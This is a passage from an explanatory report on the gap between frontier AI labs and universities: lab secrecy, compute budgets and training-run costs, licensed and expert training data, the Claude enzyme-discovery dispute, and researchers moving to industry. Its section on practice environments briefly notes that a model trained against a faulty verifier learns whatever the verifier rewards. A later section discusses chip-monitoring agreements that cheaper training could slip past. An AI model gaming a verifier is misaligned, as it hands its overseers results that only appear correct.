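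We can't tell from the reports how many months ahead the companies are, because "far more powerful" is not a measurement and the sources are anonymous. The internal models were also not completely secret. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, that came from an unreleased version of Claude. Anyone who followed the news therefore knew that Anthropic had a model with extraordinary mathematical ability, but not how Anthropic had trained it or how good it was at things Anthropic had not shown.

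### Whether secrecy makes outside safety research useless

In January 2023, before these estimates were made, someone asked on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a similar discussion site, whether company secrecy had already made independent safety research ineffective. OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work, so outsiders might be studying outdated models and reaching conclusions that didn't hold for new ones. Companies might also have done safety research they kept private, which outsiders could waste years repeating.

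Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seemed especially vulnerable. Anthropic had found that a fairly small change to a transformer's design could greatly affect how easy the model was to interpret. If a company secretly adopted a very different design, outsiders could spend their time learning to interpret models that nobody used any more.

One person on LessWrong replied that there was still plenty to learn from toy models, which are small enough for anyone to train. Researchers can use them to study, for example, how a network can fit in more features if it allows some interference between them. This is a good reply for questions about how neural networks work in general, but it helps less with finding out whether a particular company's character training works, because a toy model doesn't have a character.

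Others have argued since then that outsiders don't need to know a company's secrets as long as they can use its products. If at least one leading lab keeps selling models that are close to the best, independent researchers can study those models and use them to do research. This argument was strong while companies released their models quickly, but it would fail if they kept their best models internal.

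Another response was to share private research with selected outsiders. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), by a researcher who writes as porby, proposed a central hub for safety research that might be risky to publish. Anyone could submit work, but only approved people bound by secrecy contracts could read it.

One of porby's imagined users works at a large technology company where a team happens to find something useful for safety. The company doesn't follow up the finding because it won't make the products more capable, and doesn't publish it because that might reveal plans for future products. Outsiders never hear of the finding, even though nobody at the company thinks it is a valuable secret.

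Porby then consulted about a dozen people in the field, and none were keen to help run the hub. They thought it could be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would share nothing there that they wouldn't publish openly. This is a serious difficulty for any such scheme, because trustworthy readers don't help if a company has no reason to submit anything.

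### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about how long secrets last. Most of Shlegeris's examples, such as the existence of o1, became public within months. But if a company had found something important in 2023 and were still keeping it secret, it wouldn't be among the examples, so the known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. The size of this bias depends on how well companies can keep secrets while their employees gossip and change jobs.

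It also matters whether outsiders can reproduce methods that companies don't publish. The performance of open-weight models suggests that they can, though Shlegeris acknowledges that companies probably trained many of these models partly by distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models. Distillation lets a company copy much of a rival model's ability without learning how the rival produced it, so an open-weight model could score well even if its makers' methods were much further behind than its scores suggest.

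A reader of Shlegeris's post believed that frontier labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that these secrets spread between labs far more than to open-source developers. But the reader couldn't reconcile this with how close open-weight models seemed to be to the labs' models. Distillation might explain it, or the open models might be worse than they look, or the secrets might not matter much. Another reader suspected that makers of open models concentrate on coding and do less to keep test questions out of their training data, so the gap is wider than it appears from test scores. This second reader still agreed with Shlegeris that the labs' advantage comes mostly from compute rather than trade secrets.

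The third question is whether AI systems that do research will lengthen a company's lead. Acharya and Delaney expect a company's best internal model to help build a better one, so an outsider with only the public model would fall further behind with each generation. If AI research speeds up everyone about equally, or if experiments on scarce chips still limit progress, a company might stay only a few months ahead. But AI could also make secrets easier to keep. Today many people have to know about a research project, and some of them talk to friends at other companies. If AI agents ran most of the experiments, a company could make an important discovery that only a handful of people knew about.

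## The gap in computing power

Computing power matters to both disputes because it limits which experiments a university group can run and gives a company more chances to discover things in private. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power fairly well, because data centres are big buildings that use a lot of electricity, and companies tell investors about them. It is much harder to find out how a company divides that computing power between products, experiments and final training runs.

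### What the companies have and spend

Companies use several kinds of AI chip, so researchers convert their computing power to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier labs used in December 2025. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

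| Lab | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other things, such as recommending posts and choosing advertisements. OpenAI's computing power is easier to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that this much electricity could run 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. Computing power grew 17-fold in two years while electrical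 capacity grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) checked the OpenAI estimate by dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by plausible rental prices, which gave a broadly similar number of chips.

Most of these chips belong to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and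 part of a second data centre.

A university can rent chips from some of the same cloud companies that AI companies use, but it has far less money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting a good university cluster of 248 H100s for a year would cost about $4.3 million, slightly less than Anthropic spent every hour during those three months.

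Anthropic has also committed to spending much more, about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found this figure in the company's amended prospectus for selling shares to the public. Anthropic made these commitments partly because compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on these short-term purchases.

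Companies can borrow against income they don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $35 billion of the debt was for chips. A separate company borrowed this money to buy the chips, Anthropic promised to lease them for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some money from the chips, and the supplier, Broadcom, covers most of the remaining loss.

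Google supports the loans for the data centres in a similar way. A university would struggle to borrow like this because its experiments don't bring in revenue it could promise to lenders.

### How much goes to experiments

A large part of a lab's compute goes to serving its customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though R&D had a larger share the year before.

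Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest paid for experiments, basic research, producing artificial training data and other R&D.

This 10% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute bill from press reports and estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. It counted everything else as other R&D, including practice runs and any large final run for a model that OpenAI never released. But final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to make up half of the total.

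Smaller companies also spend more on trials than on final runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found this pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025.

Anthropic has started to publish some of this information. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that labs report how they allocate their compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason for the proposal was that compute is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, and research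 led by AI took about 12%.

Even 6% is a lot of computing. If Anthropic still had only its December 2025 compute in July, and used half of it for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, its safety researchers would have had the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s. That is more than six times the size of Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol machine that the UK makes available to researchers, though the estimate is rough and based on one week's figures.

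How much more does a lab learn from having so much compute? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, ten times as much compute makes progress about 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 22 times as fast. Progress speeds up by less than compute grows because extra compute is less useful when there are not enough people, or AI systems, to think of good experiments.

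The exponents are modelling assumptions, and applying them to a group with a thousandth of a frontier lab's compute is questionable. The formula also sets no minimum size for an experiment, although some methods start to fail only in very large models.

Tadepalli applied the formula to a different question, why research at Anthropic had sped up. The evaluation organisation METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have expanded its R&D compute at the same time to make use of the extra labour, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. This is one reason to think compute still limits what even the richest labs can find out.

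### What universities can use

Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 H100s, and in 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300. These are good machines by university standards, and researchers from many departments share them.

Governments provide larger machines. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 and announced an operations centre for it in September 2026. NAIRR gives researchers and teachers time on existing public supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other help from companies. One machine in the pilot, Vista at the University of Texas at Austin, has 600 GH200 chips, each containing a GPU about as powerful as an H100.

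The UK's version is the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, opened fully in 2025 and has 5,448 of the same GH200 chips, making it about 22 times the size of Marlowe.

Researchers usually have to apply for a block of time on a public machine and describe how they will use it. This suits a project with a clear plan, but in exploratory research a group may not know which experiment to run second until it has seen the result of the first. A researcher at a company may also have to argue for chips, but can more easily change direction partway through a project.

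A successful applicant also gets only a small part of the machine. A generous award would be 1% of Isambard-AI for a year, or 54 chips. At a realistic speed, those chips would perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, slightly less than Meta used for the final training run of Llama 2-70B in 2023. A group that used its award on such a run would have no computing time left for trial runs.

### Is the gap more than a thousandfold?

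Stanford HAI's 2024 brief on academia put the gap at "over 1000x". That was about right for a leading company and a well-equipped university at the time, but it is now too low. OpenAI had about 340 times as much computing power as a 300-chip cluster at the end of 2023, about 1,300 times as much at the end of 2024, and about 5,800 times as much at the end of 2025. A university that bought 300 chips in 2024 and kept them all running would still have seen the gap more than quadruple within a year.

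The size of the gap depends a lot on what you compare. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI. The half that OpenAI used for R&D was about 160 times the computing power of Isambard-AI and 2,900 times that of the 300-chip cluster.

The gap between individual projects can be much smaller still. In the 2021 papers that Besiroglu and colleagues studied, teams with a company member had hardware only five times as powerful as other teams had. Company researchers also run small experiments, and many of these researchers never work on a frontier training run. The gap in total compute matters most when a company wants to run a very large experiment, or thousands of medium-sized ones at once.

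The companies' computing power is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the new AI computing capacity sold worldwide doubles every nine months, and the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 370 Isambard-AIs.

OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. With better chips, this would give them about four times as much computing power as a year earlier.

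These companies can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Together they had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20% and their share grows by about a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could only grow about as fast as the world can produce chips. Universities might then fall behind more slowly, but they would still be very far behind.

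### How long a training run takes

We can use the chip counts to work out what kind of model each machine could train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed in the 16-bit number format that labs often use for training. It doesn't reach this in practice, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time for a training run is then:

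time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years (2.5 × 10⁸ seconds) on 1,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Marlowe (Stanford) | 248 | 32 years |
| Vista (part of the NAIRR pilot) | 600 | 13 years |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 17 months |
| A 100,000-chip data centre | 100,000 | 29 days |
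| All of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 40 hours |

The last row is only for scale, since OpenAI's chips are in several places and most are used for other work. The times for the public machines are too short, because they assume that one group has the whole machine and nothing breaks. Training one model for 32 years on Stanford's cluster would be impractical. Training it for 17 months on Isambard-AI would be barely feasible, but every other user would have to wait, and the model would probably be out of date when it was finished.

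Smaller training runs are more realistic. Training Llama 2-70B would take 14 weeks on Marlowe but four and a half days on Isambard-AI. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, competed with OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take about three weeks on Isambard-AI. So the UK already has a public machine big enough for the final training run of a model that was close to the frontier less than two years ago.

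A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $139 million, which is far more than a normal research grant, though a government programme could afford it. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 31 hours.

### Anthropic's statement about its training runs

The example uses 10²⁶ FLOP because of what Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less training compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. The post also included the company's pretraining loss curve.

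The figure includes reinforcement learning. An Anthropic employee clarified this, and backslashN (2026) then noted it on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Labs now do a lot of training after pretraining, so the total could have been much higher if the figure had covered only pretraining.

But "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. He thought the models below that threshold were more likely to be earlier ones in the Opus series, possibly including Opus 5. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit the wording, which doesn't establish that Anthropic trained its best model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

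The statement also doesn't cover Anthropic's unreleased models, which matter most to anyone who thinks the company has a large hidden lead.

It isn't clear how to count compute when one model helps to train another. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might have learned partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, counting only the compute used to train Opus 4.8 would leave out the compute used to train Mythos 5. A university repeating the whole process would also need a teacher model of its own, or permission to train on the outputs of someone else's.

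Nesov's earlier estimate shows how outsiders can get the number wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using about 50,000 H100s' worth of hardware. That guess relied on assumptions about things like the models' size, the amount of text per parameter and how efficiently the chips ran. He had also assumed that Anthropic used an 8-bit number format. Chips can do 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same number of FLOP can take very different amounts of hardware. After the disclosure, he guessed that Anthropic had used 16 bits and about 25,000 H100s' worth of hardware.

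OpenAI's final training runs haven't always grown either. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT. So there was already some evidence that a lab could make a better model without a bigger final run.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure directly. The company was about to sell shares, so it had a reason to look efficient but also a legal reason not to mislead investors. The disclosure is still much better evidence about Claude than outside guesses that depend on several unknown numbers.

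### What cheaper training runs would mean

In building a frontier model, knowing what to run is harder than paying for the final run. It takes computing power for experiments, or knowledge of what a lab found in its own experiments. If the final run can cost less than $139 million, a government could pay for it, so its price can't be the main reason why universities and small companies don't have a frontier model.

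OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a rough idea of the difference. If a lab spent ten times as much on R&D as on final runs, a model with a 10²⁶ FLOP final run would need about 10²⁷ FLOP altogether, which would take Isambard-AI more than 14 years. This overstates the computing needed for a single model, because OpenAI could also use what it learned from its experiments in later models. But a university starting from nothing would have to run many of those experiments itself, including the ones that showed what doesn't work.

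Epoch AI points out that if most of a lab's spending goes to exploration, a competitor that learned what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, which makes the lab's private knowledge more valuable. The competitor would still need some trials, since even companies that follow the leaders closely spend more on experiments than on final runs. Even so, a university could gain more from a list of the right settings than from another thousand chips.

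Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that from late 2022 to early 2025 growth in training compute mattered far more than shared improvements in method. The two accounts may differ partly because Kaplan had seen another year and a half of progress. He was also describing what he could see inside one company.

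The earlier data could have a problem, too. If outsiders thought that a closed model had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it had really used 10²⁶, they would attribute some of its performance to compute when it came from better methods. If Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates that were too high for the best closed models, they would have underestimated the value of those companies' secrets. Anthropic's statement is about models released after their study ended, so we don't know whether this happened.

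Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even when a final training run is cheap, researchers need compute to discover the methods that make it cheap. A lab that learns how to train a model with a third of the compute can then run three times as many experiments on the same chips. A university can do the same, but only if it knows the method.

A secret improvement therefore widens the gap. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2,900 times as much compute for R&D as a 300-chip university cluster could provide. If it also had private methods that made each operation three times as useful, its effective advantage would be nearly 9,000-fold. Nesov guessed that new pretraining methods in 2026 had an effect of about that size. Publishing the methods would remove this part of the gap without requiring more chips.

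There may be a good reason not to publish them. Some proposed international agreements on AI would limit dangerous development by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN describes one, called Plan A, that would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that anyone with enough compute to exploit it would be supervised. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, more people could train one without being noticed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that a model as good as Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the new methods.

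Final runs may also start to need a lot of computing power again. Anthropic has put off a large pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if Anthropic published the complete recipe, researchers would need 22 years on Isambard-AI to repeat the run.

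## The gaps in data and in people

Even with a complete recipe and enough chips, a university would need data to train on and people who know how to use it.

Much of the text for pretraining is free. Anyone can download Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, and much of the work is deciding which pages to keep. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, careful data selection helped its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B get results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report probably overstates the role of data selection, because the institute also used reinforcement learning. Still, the model is an encouraging example that university groups can build on.

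Outsiders can't tell how much more text the frontier labs have than universities, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the datasets for several of their largest models. Epoch AI has projected that models could use up the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. Text written by other models can't yet make up for the shortage. Stanford HAI reports that mixing it with human text can make pretraining five to ten times faster, but that the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone.

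Companies have more and more reason to look for data that isn't on the open web. Universities mostly lack four kinds of it: licensed archives, records of how people use models, work by paid experts, and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

### Licensed archives

Newspapers, publishers and online forums own a lot of good writing, and AI companies pay some of them for permission to train on it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The same year, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These prices are old, and companies keep most others secret.

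In 2025 Harvard released scans of nearly a million out-of-copyright books from its library, or about 242 billion tokens. That is about an eighth as much text as Meta used to train Llama 2-70B. Old books can replace some of what a company gets from publishers, such as long passages of well-edited prose, but not recent journalism or a forum where programmers discuss this year's software. University libraries also subscribe to thousands of journals, but a licence to read an article often doesn't include permission to train a model on it.

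### Records of how people use models

A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask for, where they rephrase a question because the answer was bad, and whether they keep the code the model wrote. The company can use this to learn which tasks matter to people and where its model fails. Some companies also train their models on customers' conversations, and in some cases customers must opt out to prevent this.

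Raw conversations usually need some work before they can be used. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI for a living, describes a contractor who goes by Katya. One of her jobs was to rate how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The conversations appeared to be with real users, many of them in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English.

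AI developers also buy records from other companies' products. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers pay up to 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) for one record of the steps a user took. A record of a complete piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested he stop making products and sell his data. These prices come from people in the industry and may be closer to the top of the market than the average. But at such prices, 10,000 records of user steps would cost $1.5–4.4 million, more than most research grants.

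The best-known free substitute is probably WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. A chatbot with 100 million users who each had one conversation a day would collect that many every 15 minutes. A million conversations are plenty for studying what people ask chatbots, but they are less useful for training an agent that works alone for hours. They come from an earlier kind of product, and they don't show whether the answers helped people afterwards.

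### Expert work

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. This is fairly easy in programming, where a computer can run the code and check whether it works. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to create one.

In her first job, Katya joined a few hundred people inventing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a long list of criteria for a good answer. One task took several hours. In training, another model can then score each of the chatbot's answers against the list. Katya's managers never told her which company she was working for, and they cancelled the project within days.

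She had found the job through Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with lawyers, doctors, writers and other experts. About 30,000 experts work through it each week. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Of that revenue, about 91% came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about two thirds went to the experts. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised another $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion.

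Recruiters offer lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a thousand three-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million, not including the data company's share.

Still, expert work costs much less than computing. Mercor received about $560 million from all its AI model customers in six months, less than 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the next three months. Mercor has competitors, so the total for expert work is higher, but a government would need much less money to give universities better training data than to match the labs' chips.

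Universities have plenty of experts. A medical school is full of doctors, and professors already write exam questions with marking schemes. But few professors would get credit for spending a month writing criteria for a model, and grants rarely pay for thousands of hours of this work. Researchers mostly use small public collections instead, such as the human choices from OpenAI and Anthropic that the Stanford group used to test DPO. These are good enough to show that a training method works, but not to make a model good at a specialty such as tax law.

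Other companies can buy the same kind of help. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Foody writes that developers of open models are customers too, and that what Mercor learns from one group of customers helps it serve another. So access to expert data differs more between companies and universities than among companies. A supplier that works for several labs may also pass on a general sense of what they are all trying to teach their models.

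### Practice environments

A practice environment is a piece of software in which a model can attempt a task and get a score. It might be a copy of an accounting program with a year of invented invoices, where the task is to find the payments that don't match the invoices. The model clicks through the program, makes corrections and stops. Another component, the verifier, then compares the accounts with the right answer. The training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely, resets the accounts and starts again.

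A written example shows a model one good answer, but a model can attempt a task in an environment thousands of times and learn from its mistakes. Huxiu reports that demand has therefore moved from labels towards tasks, environments and verifiers. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments, in July 2026. There is no good public figure for spending on environments alone, since the $500 million estimate for the Chinese labs covers a broader category.

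The open substitutes are best in mathematics and programming. Mathematicians have published many problems with known answers, and open-source software often comes with tests that a verifier can run. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago used these kinds of tests and real bug reports to build SWE-bench, which became a standard measure of how well models program.

Making the verifier reliable is hard even there. OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench had people check 500 of its problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later stopped using it. According to Huxiu, an audit of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 59.4%. The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole set is presumably lower. But a bad verifier does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns whatever the verifier rewards.

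Buyers of training data have become more careful. Huxiu reports that some model companies now run ablations, training a model with and without a batch of data to see whether the batch helps. Some found that the data was a mess and blacklisted the supplier. A university with the money could buy the same batch, but it would also have to pay for the experiments that show which batches are worth buying. Companies have little reason to share their results, which may well be worth more than the data.

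### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

University researchers also give AI companies data by using the companies' models. This became a subject of public argument in September 2026, after Anthropic credited Claude with discovering an enzyme system in phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

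Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from RNA. The agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Biologists already knew the enzyme in the system that Anthropic announced, but Claude noticed a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what the new system does.

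Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing about the repeats, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this information. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reports that he also said Claude had been able to read project files in his Google Drive and messages in Slack. He said the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins.

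Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing the system. Anadolu Ajansı reported the statement in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*.

Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work on purpose, and he says he can't show that his data played any part. In October he thought people had probably guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's technical report partly supports this. The first search ran without human intervention, but the human authors directed the later analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code.

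The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA can see the repeats, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." Claude's access to Mestre's files wouldn't normally expose them to Anthropic's agents, because those agents can't open a customer's Google Drive. His information would have had to reach them through training or Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic denies both.

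But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for it. Mestre could publish dated drafts, which would show who saw the pattern first but not how Claude found it. An independent auditor could settle that by searching Claude's training data for phrases from his drafts, such as "jumbotrons", his team's nickname for the enzymes. No published account mentions such an audit.

Mestre has said he will stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). He wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent, to keep training data separate from the data a model reads while helping someone, and to let researchers check which of their connected services an agent can reach. Until companies offer something like this, a university group with an unpublished idea must either do without some of the best research tools or show its work to a company that now does research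 in the same field.

### Where AI researchers work

Companies also hire many of the people who would otherwise do research at universities. The best figures come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking scientific papers to their authors' confidential Census Bureau records of jobs and pay. It counts people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field. Most earlier studies relied on publications alone, so they tended to lose track of people who joined a company and stopped publishing. The census records still include these people as long as they have a job that the records cover.

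| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who work in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Pay at the 99th percentile, industry | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Pay at the 99th percentile, universities | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |

"Industry" here means any employer that isn't a university, college or business school, so it includes hospitals and non-profit institutes. Only some of the 68% work for technology companies, and fewer still work for frontier labs.

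The pay figures are thresholds in 2015 dollars, so one industry researcher in a hundred earned more than about $1.94 million in 2021. They include shares once an employee fully owns them, but not any later rise in the shares' value, so Akcigit and colleagues think the figures are somewhat too low. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, partly because the field took in many more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less than professors.

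The share of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, moves to large, established firms became much more common after 2017, while moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, which came out that year and gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and chips. But they define an established firm as one at least 20 years old, and Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may have come from Google being newly counted as established.

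### Whether moving makes researchers publish less

After AI researchers left universities, they published about 65% fewer papers a year and produced 530% more patents. Akcigit and colleagues measured these changes three years after the move, relative to AI researchers who had moved from one university to another. The results cover moves to any employer outside universities, not just to large companies.

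The patent figure sounds enormous because most academics have no patents. The chance that a researcher produced at least one in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points, or about a third.

The comparison is set up well to test whether the move caused this. Both groups had changed jobs, so it doesn't compare job changers with people who stayed put, and it matches people by age, field and the year they moved. The two groups also had similar trends in papers and patents over the three years before moving, so we can largely rule out the idea that people who left were already publishing less and less.

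But researchers choose when to leave. Someone who is tired of writing papers and wants to build products may take a company job for that reason, and might have published less even at a university. The study can't separate this change of plan from the effect of the new job, and it describes leaving as "associated with" a sharp decline in publishing. The job probably makes some difference, since a company can decide what its employees publish, but the study doesn't establish that the move caused the whole 65% fall.

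AI companies still disclose some of their work in patents, which have to explain how an invention works and which anyone can read. A computer scientist can learn something about what Google is doing from its patents, though they take longer to appear than preprints and others may need permission to use the inventions. The details that matter most for repeating a training run, such as the data mixture and the settings, are easier to keep as trade secrets.

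These results are based on job moves between 2004 and 2018, when several big companies encouraged their researchers to publish. A researcher who joins a frontier lab in 2026 may well stop publishing more abruptly.

### Pay, hiring and enrolment since 2021

The census data end a year before ChatGPT appeared. For the years since, we mostly have press reports and the experience of individual departments.

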